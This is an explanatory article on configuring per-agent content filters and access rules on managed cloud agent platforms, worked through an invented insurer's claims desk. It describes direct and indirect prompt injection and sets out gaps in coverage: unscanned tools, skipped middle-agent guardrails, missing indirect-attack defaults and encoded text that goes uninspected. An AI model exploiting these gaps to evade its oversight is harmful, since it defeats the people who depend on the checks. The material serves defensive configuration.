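# Setting different safety guardrails for different agents on managed cloud platforms

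## Agents, roles and content filters

A managed agent platform is a cloud service that hosts AI agents and supplies their models, tools, memory and safety controls. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run one. A company using such a platform can split work among several agents and give each its own guardrail. A guardrail is a named set of automatic checks on the text going into or out of a model, an agent or a tool. An agent's role is its job, together with the data and tools that come with it. A role profile is the group of guardrail settings the company chooses for that role.

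The three companies change these products almost monthly. Unless otherwise dated, the product details below come from the companies' documentation as of early December 2026.

### What a managed agent platform supplies

Microsoft defines an agent as a large language model combined with instructions and tools. The model generates text, the instructions set its goals and limits, and the tools are functions that the surrounding software can run at the model's request, such as a file search or a call to another program. An agent can look something up, act on what it finds and continue through several steps, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text.

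Microsoft's platform, Foundry Agent Service, hosts the agent, manages its conversations and tool calls, and records each step for later inspection. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers an equivalent called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AWS's *Overview* lists parts that customers can use together or separately, including a runtime that isolates each session, a memory service, an identity service and a gateway that turns a company's existing programs into tools. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform overview* lists much the same parts for Google's platform, the successor to Vertex AI, along with Model Armor, a service that screens text. Clark (2026), in *What’s new in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, announced on 29 July that Google's runtime, agent identity and gateway were generally available.

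All three platforms can give an agent its own identity, so a company can grant a permission to one agent and withhold it from another.

### One request through the agent loop

Consider an insurer that runs its claims desk on such a platform with four agents. An intake agent talks to customers and delegates work. A records agent reads policies and claim files, which are full of names, addresses and medical details. A research agent reads the web for repair prices and weather reports. A payments agent can issue refunds. The intake agent is the supervisor, meaning the agent that receives a request and delegates it, and the other three are its collaborators. The insurer is invented, but the arrangement is an ordinary one: AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes a mortgage assistant in which a supervisor sorts questions among three specialists, each with access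 to its own tools and guardrails. (AWS has since closed that older product to new customers and directs them to AgentCore.)

Suppose a customer writes that hail cracked her wing mirror, the garage charged her $80, and she would like the money back. The documentation for Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit that works with AgentCore, describes what happens next as a loop. Her message becomes the first entry in the intake agent's conversation history. The software sends that history to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software checks the request's format, runs the tool for the model, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

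In the insurer's case, the first request goes to the records agent, which runs its own loop to search the claim file and returns the terms of her policy. The second goes to the research agent, which reads a page or two and reports that there was hail that day. The third goes to the payments agent, which calls the refund function. The intake agent's model then writes a reply to the customer, and its loop ends.

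Each call to the model includes the original request and every tool call and result so far, so a sentence from a web page that entered the history at the second step is still there at the fifth. Strands Agents puts tool results, including text from a stranger's web page, in messages with the role "user", the same role it uses for the customer's own words.

A check can run at several points in this loop, called checkpoints. Microsoft calls them intervention points and offers four: the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the final output. Blocking disrupts more work inside a loop than in a chat. In Strands Agents, a tool error goes back to the model, which can try another way, but a guardrail intervention stops the loop. If a guardrail mistakenly blocked the payments step, the customer would not get her refund, even though two other agents had done their work correctly.

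### What a guardrail checks

Most of the checks are classifiers, models that sort text into categories. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six categories for its content filters: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. Microsoft's list has no separate category for insults but adds self-harm and a check on whether an agent's tool use fits the user's task.

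Denied topics are categories that the customer defines. The insurer might describe "advice on suing a third party" and supply a few sample phrases, and the filter then tries to recognise the topic however it is worded. AWS's *Prerequisites for using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends a short, precise description and warns against negative definitions. Word lists can hold up to 10,000 entries and match only exact words or phrases of up to three words, so they suit a competitor's name or a set of swear words but miss paraphrases.

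Personal-data checks look for items such as dates of birth and social security numbers. AWS detects these probabilistically and also lets customers define fixed patterns, such as the format of an insurer's policy numbers. When a guardrail finds a match, it either blocks the text or masks the item and lets the rest of the message through. Bedrock's guardrails can also check whether an answer is faithful to its source documents or consistent with a set of logical rules. They do not inspect reasoning blocks, the intermediate working that some models write before they answer.

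Much of the trouble with agents comes from prompt attacks. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the agent, as a dishonest claimant might to the intake agent. It is indirect when it arrives through a document, a web page or a tool, as when the research agent opens a page on hail damage that contains hidden instructions for any AI that reads it. In the indirect case, the customer may be honest, and a check on her message will find nothing because the hostile text enters later, in a tool response. Microsoft lists "user prompt attacks" and "indirect attacks" as separate risks. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* uses a related term, jailbreaking, for getting around the safety rules built into a model so that it produces content it would otherwise refuse.

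Model Armor examines each prompt and response separately, with no record of the earlier conversation, and it does not decode encoded text. An attack spread over several innocuous messages therefore never appears whole in anything the service inspects.

### Severity, confidence and thresholds

A classifier's score can measure severity, which is how harmful the content is, or confidence, which is the estimated probability that the content belongs to the harmful category. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters for its Gemini models that compute both scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and use them together by default. It notes that either score can be high while the other is low.

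The difference between confidence and severity matters to an insurer. If a customer reports that another driver punched him after a collision, a classifier can assign high confidence that the text concerns violence, so raising the confidence threshold would not let it through. But under Microsoft's published definitions, a personal experience of violence without violent intent has low severity, so a filter that acts only on medium severity and above would let the claim through. An ambiguous remark that might be a bomb threat is the reverse case, because a real threat would be serious but it is hard to tell whether the remark is one.

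A check's threshold is the score at which it acts, and vendors label thresholds differently. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes settings by filter strength, so "high" is the strictest setting. Microsoft and Google name the lowest grade that the filter acts on, so "high" is the most lenient.

| Setting | AWS, by confidence | Microsoft, by severity | Google Cloud (Model Armor), by confidence |
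|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Blocks high only | Flags low and above | Flags low and above |
| Medium | Blocks medium and high | Flags medium and above | Flags medium and above |
| High | Blocks low, medium and high | Flags high only | Flags high only |

Microsoft's documentation labels its Low setting "least restrictive" and its High setting "most restrictive". If the settings behave as the same documentation describes, these labels are backwards, because the Low setting flags everything from low severity upwards and so flags the most. An engineer who copied "high" from Amazon's service to Microsoft's, expecting the same strictness, would get a looser filter.

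Wherever the threshold is set, the check will let some harmful text pass (a missed detection) and stop some legitimate text (a false alarm). Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer receives 1,000 messages in a day, of which 20 are attempts at prompt injection, and that a detector gives each message a confidence score from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.8, it blocks 12 attacks and 5 legitimate messages, so there are 8 missed detections and 5 false alarms. With the threshold at 0.4, it blocks 18 attacks and 60 legitimate messages. Missed detections fall to 2, but more than three quarters of the 78 blocked messages are now legitimate. This happens even though the detector blocks only about 6 per cent of legitimate messages, because there are 980 of them and only 20 attacks.

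Google therefore advises customers to start with thresholds at medium or high and to run the filters first in a mode that logs violations without blocking them. The insurer could then count false alarms before they affect its own customers.

### Why one setting does not fit four roles

Each of the insurer's agents has different risks. The intake agent deals with the public, so it is exposed to abuse and direct prompt injection, and it may also say something improper in the company's name. The records agent can disclose one customer's file to another. The research agent can pick up hidden instructions from a web page and pass them along in its summary, or leak data by putting a claimant's name and diagnosis into a search query. The payments agent can pay the wrong person or pay too much.

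If the insurer writes a single guardrail for all four agents, blocking personal data will stop the records agent from doing its job, because nearly every useful answer it gives contains some. Allowing personal data will let the research agent's leaking query through. No intermediate setting solves this, because the same check would have to allow personal data for the records agent and block it for the research agent.

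Two agents may need the same filter at different thresholds. The research agent reads strangers' text all day and customers never write to it directly, so the insurer might accept a sensitive injection detector there even if it blocks some harmless pages. At intake, the same sensitivity could block a customer who asks the agent to ignore her last message because she got the date wrong. A shared threshold will be too loose for the research agent or too strict for the intake agent, and probably a little of both.

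Microsoft builds this reasoning into a guided set-up for Foundry agents, which is still in preview. Its questions cover who will use the agent, where its inputs come from, whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it calls external tools or takes consequential actions. The set-up then proposes controls for each checkpoint based on the answers. Microsoft advises answering the questions separately for every agent, even when several share a model. An agent for internal teams gets lighter controls than one for the public, on the assumption that its users are trusted. That distinction needs care in a system like the insurer's, because members of the public don't write to the records agent directly, but the requests it receives from the intake agent are based on what they wrote.

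### Content checks, access rules and defence in depth

Content filters are not enough to protect the payments agent. A request to refund $4,000 to a certain account contains no hate, violence or forbidden words, and it may show no sign of injection if the manipulation happened two agents earlier. Content filters check only text, so they may miss such a request. The insurer needs an access rule here, which decides whether to allow an action based on the agent, the tool and the circumstances.

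AgentCore's Policy component intercepts every tool call that passes through the platform's gateway before the tool runs. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) describes Policy's controls as deterministic and outside the agent's code. The same call under the same conditions therefore gets the same decision, and no wording in a prompt can change the rule. David Richardson, the AWS vice-president for AgentCore, gave VentureBeat the example of a customer service agent that may refund up to $100, with a further condition on anything higher. Such a rule would allow the $80 for the mirror but block the $4,000 unless it met the further condition.

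AWS extended the idea on 1 December 2026 with a preview of its Greenlight service. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that customers turn their guidelines for an agent into formal rules and then use mathematical logic to prove that the agent will stay within them. The proof covers only the rules the customer wrote, so if the insurer's only rule is the $100 limit, an agent could pay every fraudulent $90 request and still comply.

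A company therefore has reason to use both kinds of control, along with others, so that if one fails, the rest still apply. This approach is called defence in depth. Google Cloud warns in its safety guidance for Gemini that determined attackers may still get past the model's default protections. It says its content filters work independently of the model, so an attacker who manipulates the model must still get past the filter. Microsoft also recommends other measures, such as isolating sensitive operations or requiring human approval for them, and logging everything an agent does.

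In the insurer's system, a hidden instruction on a web page might get past the injection detector, remain in the research agent's summary and lead the intake agent to request a $4,000 refund. The access rule would still block that request. It would allow a $90 refund, though, and the insurer would then depend on a person who approves payments or on someone who later reads the log.

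## 2023 to mid-2025: from one filter per model to one guardrail per agent

### Filters on a model deployment

To use a model on Microsoft's cloud, a company first creates a deployment, a named copy of the model that its software can call. The first content filters that customers could adjust applied to these deployments. Microsoft (2023) announced them at that year's Build conference for Azure OpenAI Service, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, and described them as lists of allowed and banned words. That November, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) described finer controls. By default, the filters acted on content of medium severity or higher, and customers could already make them stricter. Now customers could also set them to act only on high-severity content, but they still needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off.

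As of July 2025, Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* described a filter that checks both the prompt and the model's output, with separate settings for each. A company can use one filter configuration on several deployments, but each deployment holds only one configuration at a time, so adding a second replaces the first.

One filter per model worked well enough when each application had its own model, but less well for agents. In a September 2025 post on Microsoft's support forum, *How to enable Content Filters for Azure AI Foundry Agents?*, Skytt (2025) asked how to put an existing filter on an agent. Aryan Parashar, a moderator for Microsoft, answered that this was impossible because filters were attached to deployments, and an agent was subject to the filter on the deployment it used.

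If the insurer had built its four agents on a single deployment at that time, all four would have had the same filter and thresholds. Microsoft's personal-data filter, then in preview, would have been on for both the records agent and the research agent or off for both. To set it differently for each, the insurer would have needed a second deployment of the same model with a different filter. It would have needed four deployments to give every agent its own filter settings.

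That arrangement is easy to break, because the filter stays with the deployment when the agent moves. If an engineer switched the research agent to a deployment of a newer model and forgot to add the filter, the agent would get Microsoft's defaults. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, as it stood in December 2025, the defaults included detection of direct prompt attacks but not of indirect ones. The research agent would have lost the check it most needed. (Even when switched on, the check for indirect attacks required developers to mark off documents in the prompt in a set format.)

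Microsoft let developers who called a model directly instead name a filter configuration in the header of each request, which overrode the deployment's own configuration for that call. A company that wrote its own agent loop could therefore use one deployment with a different filter for each agent. A misspelt name returned an error, so a typo would not silently remove the intended filter. Parashar did not offer this option for agents that Microsoft hosted.

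Separate deployments may not have been enough either. *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working* (Klymok, 2025), a forum post from December 2025, describes a filter that was added to a deployment but never acted when Klymok tried to trigger every category through an agent using that deployment. Anshika Varshney, another Microsoft moderator, replied that the filter worked in direct tests of the model, and that the older version of Foundry might not be enforcing it on calls from agents. Other users had reported similar problems, and Microsoft's product team was investigating. One forum exchange cannot show how common the fault was, but it is a good reason to test a filter through the agent as well as on the model.

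### One guardrail for each Bedrock agent

Amazon attached guardrails to agents before Microsoft did, but probably some time after its agent service launched. AWS's *Boost generative AI application development with Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2023), which announced the service's general availability on 28 November 2023, mentions encryption but not guardrails. An early edition of AWS's *get_agent_version*, a reference page for Python programmers, lists no guardrail among an agent's stored settings, but a later edition includes one.

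AWS's *Implement safeguards for your application by associating a guardrail with your agent* gives two ways to attach a guardrail when creating or updating an agent: in the web console, or by adding a guardrail configuration to the create or update request. AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration* lists only two fields, the guardrail's identifier and its version, which is either a number or the word DRAFT. A numbered version is a fixed copy, whereas DRAFT is the copy that people are still editing. An insurer that wants its payments agent to keep the guardrail it was tested with would therefore use a numbered version.

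With this arrangement, the records agent and the research agent could run on the same model with different guardrails. The insurer could allow personal data in one and block it in the other without setting up the model twice.

However, the guardrail was the same for everyone who used the agent. AWS stores it as part of each agent version, a saved copy of the agent's settings. When an application calls the agent, it supplies an agent identifier, an alias that points to a version, a session identifier and the user's text. The full parameter list, as reproduced in the documentation for Paws, a toolkit for calling AWS from the R programming language, has no field for choosing a guardrail. The closest setting in AWS's own reference is an interval that controls how the guardrail runs on a reply sent in pieces.

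In *Dynamic Guardrails Per Session in Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an undated question on AWS's user forum, Maor explained why this was a problem. Maor's company sold one product to many customers with different moderation preferences, and did not want to build a separate agent for each. AWS staff confirmed that an agent could not change guardrails from one session to the next. They suggested ApplyGuardrail, a function that checks text against any guardrail without calling a model. The application would run it on the user's message before calling the agent, and on the agent's reply before passing it on.

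The workaround checks only the user's message and the agent's final response, so the customer-specific guardrail does not check a web page that enters through a tool. It can also make filtering stricter but not more lenient, because the agent's own guardrail still runs. If the insurer handled claims for two brokers and one wanted a lenient filter for insults, the agent's own filter would have to be lenient, and the workaround would have to apply the other broker's stricter rules.

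AWS later offered a real exception with inline agents, which an application defines when it calls them. AWS's *Configure an inline agent at runtime* lists guardrails among the settings a developer can choose in the call, along with the model, instructions and tools. The example code in AWS's *Invoke an inline agent* marks only the session identifier and the encryption key as fixed for a conversation, so the guardrail can apparently change between messages. The insurer could look up which broker a customer came from and send the matching guardrail with the request.

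That flexibility moves responsibility for setting the guardrail from the agent's saved settings to the application's code. AWS's reference page for the call, *InvokeInlineAgent*, lists the guardrail as optional. If a programmer leaves it out, the agent runs without one unless a company-wide rule supplies it.

### Which guardrails lie on a request's path

AWS previewed multi-agent collaboration in December 2024 and announced its general availability on 10 March 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock now supports multi-agent collaboration*, 2025). Developers could give every agent on a team, including the supervisor, its own guardrail, but they didn't have to. In *Introducing multi-agent collaboration capability for Amazon Bedrock (preview)*, AWS demonstrates a supervisor that plans a social media campaign with two collaborators, one that writes posts and one that predicts how they will perform. The demonstration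 mentions guardrails as an option for the collaborators but leaves the settings at their defaults.

A supervisor can work in two modes. In supervisor mode, the intake agent's guardrail checks the customer's message about her cracked mirror. The intake agent then delegates the work as before, though it can call the records and research agents at the same time instead of in turn. It writes the reply itself, and its guardrail checks that reply before it goes to the customer.

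It is less clear what the three collaborators' guardrails check. AWS describes an agent's guardrail as a safeguard on "model responses or user messages". It does not state, there or in its guide to multi-agent collaboration, whether a supervisor's request counts as a user message when it reaches a collaborator, or whether a guardrail checks the collaborator's answer before the supervisor's model receives it. Both may well be true, since AWS gives collaborators all the capabilities of ordinary Bedrock agents, but the insurer should test this before relying on it. It could add an invented word to the records agent's blocked words but not to the intake agent's, then send a request that makes the intake agent pass the word on. AWS's trace, a log of each agent's steps, should help show where the request stopped.

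Even if the collaborator's guardrail runs, it may check only a paraphrase of the customer's message, because the intake agent can reword the message before delegating it. An injection detector on the payments agent might then examine a polite refund request but not the sentence that prompted it. A developer can also have the supervisor pass the whole conversation to a collaborator. AWS recommends this where continuity matters but advises against it for specialised agents, which a long history can confuse. Privacy is another reason to leave it off for the research agent, because personal details in the history could end up in its search queries.

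The March 2025 release let supervisors send a collaborator a reference to a piece of data instead of copying the data into each request. AWS presented this as a way to save time and money, but did not explain whether a guardrail on the collaborator would check the data or only the reference.

The second mode, supervisor with routing, is for speed. The supervisor first tries to send a simple request straight to one collaborator, and the service forwards that collaborator's answer to the user. If the request is complex or its intent is unclear, the system falls back to supervisor mode. For example, if the customer asks only for the deductible on her policy, the intake agent routes the question to the records agent, and she receives the records agent's answer unchanged.

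| Stage | Guardrail in supervisor mode | Guardrail in routing mode, simple request |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message arrives | Intake agent's | Intake agent's |
| The intake agent passes on work | AWS does not say whether each collaborator's runs | AWS does not say whether the chosen collaborator's runs |
| The reply goes to the customer | Intake agent's | Records agent's; AWS does not say whether the intake agent's also runs |

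The bottom row matters most to the insurer because the records agent's guardrail has to let personal data through. In supervisor mode, the intake agent's guardrail can mask a social security number before the reply goes out. In routing mode, the insurer cannot count on that second check, and a guardrail written for an internal agent may be the only one applied before data from the claim files reaches the public. It is safer to give any collaborator that can receive routed requests an output filter suitable for customers, or to use supervisor mode for agents that cannot work with such a filter.

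The router can also choose the wrong agent. *Avoiding Incorrect Routing in Bedrock Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a developer's post on AWS's forum, describes a chatbot with one agent for adding items and another for viewing them. Just after a user had added an item, a request to view the list sometimes went to the adding agent, which replied that it could not view items. A similar mistake at the insurer would also apply the wrong guardrail. For example, if the router sent a policy question to the research agent, the question would go through a sensitive injection detector that the insurer had tuned for web pages.

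An inline agent can also supervise one of these teams, with either inline or ordinary collaborators. AWS provides a separate guardrail field for each inline collaborator. For an ordinary collaborator, the request contains a name, an instruction, an alias and a choice about sharing history, but no guardrail. That agent keeps the guardrail in its saved version, and the supervisor's caller can't change it in the request.

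### The agent in the middle of a chain

OpenAI released its Agents SDK on 11 March 2025, the day after AWS's announcement. Willison's *OpenAI Agents SDK* describes it as a Python library that replaced an earlier research project called Swarm. The library runs inside a company's own program, so developers can use it on a managed agent platform as well as on their own machines. In a handoff, one agent transfers control of the conversation to another, which may then answer the user. A Bedrock supervisor in supervisor mode instead gets its collaborators' answers back and writes the reply itself.

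Developers also attach guardrails to individual agents in OpenAI's SDK. *Guardrails*, part of the SDK's documentation as of March 2026, gives the reason that "different agents often require different guardrails". But an agent's input guardrails run only if it is the first agent in the workflow, and its output guardrails run only if it is the last. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* still included the same rule in November 2026.

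Suppose the insurer builds its claims desk with this library. The intake agent hands a conversation off to the records agent, which hands it off to the payments agent to write the final reply. The intake agent's input guardrails check the customer's message, and the payments agent's output guardrails check the reply. The records agent is neither first nor last, so its input and output guardrails, including any personal-data filter, don't run.

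If the customer had wanted only her policy terms, the records agent would have given the final answer and its output guardrails would have run. The same guardrails can therefore run in one conversation and not in the next. Testing the records agent alone would not reveal this, because an agent working alone is both first and last, so all its guardrails run. The insurer would have to test whole conversations, including some in which the records agent is neither first nor last.

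OpenAI's remedy is the tool guardrail, which runs before or after every call to a particular function, whichever agent makes the call. It can allow the call, reject it with a message to the model, or stop the whole run with an error. The insurer could put one on the function that searches claim files to restore a check in the middle of the chain. But if the records and payments agents share that function, they also share its checks. To give them different ones, the insurer would need two copies of the function, much as it would once have needed two deployments on Microsoft's platform.

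According to OpenAI's March 2026 documentation, tool guardrails cover only functions that developers define themselves. They do not cover the tools that OpenAI hosts, or the built-in ones for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches to files. If the research agent used a hosted web search, the insurer could not use a tool guardrail to screen the results for hidden instructions. To screen them this way, it would have to wrap a search service in its own function.

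Even a guardrail that does run can act too late. By default, an input guardrail runs at the same time as the agent it protects, to save time, and OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used a tool before the guardrail is triggered. This hardly matters for an agent that looks up opening hours, but for one that can issue refunds, the insurer should choose the other setting, in which the model doesn't start until the check has finished.

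Human approval applies more widely than the agent-level guardrails. If a developer marks a tool as needing approval, the run pauses before the tool acts, even when the request comes from an agent further down the chain. OpenAI lets the application save the paused run and resume it later, so a claims manager could review a refund the next morning.

Model-level filters can also cover the agent in the middle. If the insurer's program called a model on a filtered Microsoft deployment, the filter would apply to both the intake agent's and the records agent's calls, wherever the agents were in the chain. All agents on that deployment would share its filter settings unless the program used Microsoft's request header to name a different filter for each one.

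## From late 2025: Microsoft Foundry attaches guardrails to individual agents

In September 2025 a Microsoft moderator told a customer that the only filter an agent could have was the one on its model deployment. Late that year Microsoft began to offer guardrails for individual agents, as a preview. The insurer could now run its four agents on a single deployment and give each one different settings. It could also check an agent's tool calls and the text its tools returned. Unless a later date is given, the details below come from Microsoft's documentation as of May and June 2026.

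### Risk, checkpoint and action

A Foundry guardrail is a set of controls, each of which specifies a risk to look for, one or more checkpoints to inspect, and an action to take on a match. For example, a control might check tool responses for indirect attacks, and annotate and block any it finds. Annotating attaches the classifier's finding to the result, where the calling program can read it.

Microsoft lets customers annotate violations without blocking them on a model, but on an agent they can only do both together. If the insurer wanted to log violations for a while before blocking any, as Google advises, it would have to do so on a model. It could send old customer messages to a model deployment with the same controls set to annotate, and count how many legitimate ones the filter flagged. Because models have no tool checkpoints, this trial would not measure false alarms in tool calls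 or tool responses.

A developer builds a guardrail in Foundry's web portal by adding controls, choosing the agents and models it will apply to, and naming it. Every new guardrail starts with some default controls. According to Microsoft, most customers can change the settings of the controls for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on user input and output, but cannot delete them. A developer can leave the tool checkpoints between input and output with no controls.

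One guardrail can serve several agents and models. If a developer assigns a guardrail with tool controls to a model, Foundry skips those controls. A new assignment takes effect immediately, so Microsoft advises trying it on a non-production agent. When a control blocks something in the portal's test window, a message shows the risk and the checkpoint. The insurer could then see whether the customer's question or something in her claim file had stopped the records agent.

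### What stops at each checkpoint

| Checkpoint | What Foundry scans | What a block does |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The message sent to the agent | Keeps the message from the model and halts the interaction |
| Tool call | The agent's choice of tool and the data it wants to send | Prevents the tool from running and stops the agent until it gets new input |
| Tool response | Everything the tool returns, before it enters the agent's memory | Stops the agent at once and keeps the text out of its memory |
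| Output | The final reply | Withholds the reply |

Blocking user input does the least damage because the agent has not acted yet. By the time a guardrail checks the output, the payments agent may already have issued a refund, and blocking its closing message would not reverse it. The important checkpoint for that agent is the tool call, the last one before the action takes effect.

For the research agent it is the tool response, because blocking a hostile sentence there keeps it out of the conversation history. The check also appears to need less preparation than the older one on model deployments, because Foundry starts from the tool's full response. The older check worked only if developers marked off documents in the prompt.

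Foundry can check for some risks only at certain points. It looks for direct prompt attacks only in user input, because by definition they occur there. The task adherence check looks for tool calls that do not match the user's intent and replies that are inconsistent with the request. It might catch a payments agent that tried to refund $4,000 after receiving a request for $80. It would have much less evidence of a problem if a web page had misled the intake agent into asking for $4,000, because the call would then match the request that the payments agent received.

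A stopped agent waits for new input. In a chat, the person can rephrase the question, but in the insurer's system the research agent's next input comes from the intake agent. The insurer should test what the intake agent receives after a block and whether it resends the same request.

Each checkpoint also adds a delay, which Microsoft estimates at 50 to 100 milliseconds, depending partly on the length of the text and the number of active controls. An agent that calls one tool passes through four checkpoints, which adds 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, and each further tool call adds another 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The delays add up when several agents work in turn. For busy systems, Microsoft suggests starting with only the essential controls.

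### From questions to controls

The guided set-up spares a developer from choosing each control by hand. Microsoft describes how the answers lead to proposals:

| Answer about the agent | Controls that the set-up proposes |
|---|---|
| The public will use it | Stricter content filtering and jailbreak protection |
| It handles personally identifiable information | Personal-data detection and data protection |
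| It calls external tools | Validation of tool responses, and spotlighting |
| It can take consequential actions | Task adherence and validation of actions |
| It writes, changes or runs code | Protected-material detection and code-safety controls |

Protected material is text or code under copyright. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so that the model can tell it apart from instructions.

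The developer can edit the proposals before accepting them, and the insurer would need to. It would truthfully answer that its records agent handles personal data, and the set-up would propose detecting that data. But the questions don't cover whether an agent is supposed to pass personal data on. The records agent's job is to return that data, and an agent's controls can only block, so the proposed check could stop the agent in the middle of an ordinary claim.

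With the research agent, the mistake would be the opposite. It is meant to read public web pages, so a developer might well answer that it handles no sensitive data. Nothing would then prompt the set-up to propose a personal-data check, which could catch a claimant's name and diagnosis before they enter a search query. It would be safer to base the answer on the data that could reach the agent than on the data it is meant to handle.

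Microsoft's overview of guardrails, however, lists spotlighting as unavailable for agents, along with groundedness, which checks whether an answer is faithful to its source documents. A developer can add either control to an agent's guardrail, but it does not take effect. The set-up guide contradicts the overview on spotlighting, and both date from the same month. Until a test shows otherwise, the insurer should assume that its research agent does not have spotlighting.

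### Thresholds by what they block

The controls for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm also need a severity threshold. Low blocks the most and High the least, although Microsoft's documentation labels them the other way round. Two pages still had the reversed labels in June 2026, and there is no sign that Microsoft has corrected them since.

Other Microsoft documentation leaves little doubt that the labels are wrong. The default threshold for text models is medium, which Microsoft says filters content rated medium or higher. For image models, the default is low, which filters content rated low or higher.

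The portal's wording may be the source of the confusion. Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* has students raise the setting for hate to "Highest blocking". A high blocking level is strict, but a high severity threshold is lenient, so anyone who shortens both to "high" can easily swap them. Microsoft's configuration advice seems to reflect the same mix-up, because it recommends starting restrictive by using higher severity thresholds and then adjusting downward. A team that followed this literally would start with the loosest filter and tighten it.

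The insurer can settle the matter with a test. A customer's account of being punched after a collision counts as low severity under Microsoft's definitions, so a violence filter should block it when set to Low and allow it when set to Medium or High. On a model deployment, the annotations show the classifier's severity rating and whether the filter acted.

It should repeat the test in its customers' languages. Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. They can work in other languages, but accuracy may vary, so a threshold that suits English claims may miss more or block more in Polish.

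### When an agent's guardrail replaces its model's

Once an agent has its own guardrail, Foundry ignores the guardrail on the agent's model. In Microsoft's example, the model deployment has a violence filter set to a threshold of High on user input and output, while the agent has a threshold of Low on both and no violence control on tool calls or tool responses.

Foundry then scans the user's message and the final reply at Low. It does not scan the agent's tool calls, the data sent with them, or the tools' responses for violence. Low blocks more than High, so the agent is stricter than its model at the two points Foundry scans, although a developer who trusted the labels would conclude the opposite. The deployment's filter does not cover the unscanned steps either, though a developer could reasonably expect it to keep checking everything the model writes, including tool calls.

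Full replacement helps the insurer because its deployment can block personal data for most agents while the records agent's own guardrail allows it. A Foundry agent's guardrail can remove restrictions as well as add them, while the workaround that AWS staff suggested for Bedrock agents could only add them. AWS and Google have their own rules for combining settings from different levels.

The disadvantage is that giving an agent its own guardrail can remove protection. Suppose the insurer's security team turns on detection of indirect attacks for the shared deployment. Later, a developer gives the research agent its own guardrail to keep personal data out of search queries, but does not include the indirect-attack control. Foundry then stops looking for hidden instructions in the web pages the agent reads. A developer should therefore start with a copy of the deployment's guardrail and list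 every control the agent needs.

### What an agent gets by default

According to Microsoft's overview, an agent without its own guardrail generally inherits the one on its model deployment. An agent gets Microsoft's default guardrail, Microsoft.DefaultV2, only if the deployment uses it or a developer assigns it to the agent.

Removing an agent's guardrail may have a different result from never assigning one. According to Microsoft's portal instructions, an agent returns to the Microsoft default when a developer deselects it. If that is accurate, two agents on the same deployment with no assigned guardrail could have different protection because one of them used to have its own.

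The difference matters for an agent that reads the web because Microsoft's list of default protections does not include protection against prompt injection through documents and web pages. The list covers the four content categories, protected material and prompt injection by users. Protection against injection through documents and web pages was also missing from the defaults in December 2025.

For hosted agents the rule changes again. A hosted agent runs the developer's own code, packed into a container that Foundry operates, whereas a developer sets up an ordinary Foundry agent by choosing a model, instructions and tools. Microsoft (2026) expected hosted agents to become generally available by early July 2026. According to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, an optional setting in the agent's definition determines the guardrail:

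```json
"rai_config": {
  "rai_policy_name": "<full resource ID of the guardrail>"
}
```

RAI stands for "responsible AI", and an RAI policy is the form in which Azure, Microsoft's cloud, stores a guardrail. The setting has three possible results:

| Hosted agent's definition | Guardrail at runtime |
|---|---|
| `rai_config` with a policy ID | The guardrail with that ID |
| `rai_config` without a policy ID | Microsoft.DefaultV2 |
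| No `rai_config` | None |

The general rule alone would suggest that the last of these agents inherits its model's guardrail. If the agent's code calls a model on a filtered Foundry deployment, the deployment's filter should still apply to those calls, as it does for any other program. If the code calls a model hosted elsewhere, there may be no content filter at all.

The guardrail's ID is also easy to get wrong, because the required form varies. A model deployment and the request header that overrides its guardrail both identify a guardrail by its short name, but a hosted agent needs the full resource ID, a long path that includes the subscription and the account.

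To verify the setting, a developer can retrieve the saved agent version and look for the policy ID under `rai_config`. This confirms only what Foundry has stored, so Microsoft also describes a live test in which the developer sends the agent a prompt that the guardrail should block. If the guardrail works, the service rejects the request before the agent runs and returns error 400 with the code `content_filter`. If the agent answers normally, the policy probably does not cover that category or severity.

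The live test covers only the input check. Microsoft says a hosted agent's guardrail screens the prompts the agent receives and the responses it returns, but does not mention tool calls. If the insurer wrote its research agent as a hosted agent, it should not rely on Foundry to inspect the web pages the agent's code downloads.

Checking agents one at a time is impractical in a large company. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, from 18 November 2026, announced a dashboard that shows whether the required safety controls are in place across all of a company's agents. It would be a quick way to find a hosted agent that someone had deployed without the setting.

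### Tools that the checks can and cannot reach

A control on tool calls or tool responses works only if the tool supports scanning. Microsoft lists eight tools that do. For any other tool, the control still appears in the agent's guardrail but has no effect.

The list is much shorter than the list of tools an agent can use. The table compares it with the tools in Microsoft's transparency note for the agent service, plus functions that developers write themselves.

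| Tool | What it gives the agent | On the list for scanning? |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Search, SharePoint, Fabric Data Agent | The company's documents and data | Yes |
| Grounding with Bing Search, Bing Custom Search | Web search | Yes |
| Browser Automation | Control of a web browser | Yes |
| Azure Functions, OpenAPI tools | The company's own programs and outside services | Yes |
| MCP servers | Outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard | No |
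| Code Interpreter | A place to write and run Python code | No |
| Custom functions | Functions in the developer's own program | No |
| Agent2Agent | Calls to other agents | No |
| Computer Use, Logic Apps, Deep Research, File Search, image generation | Various | No |

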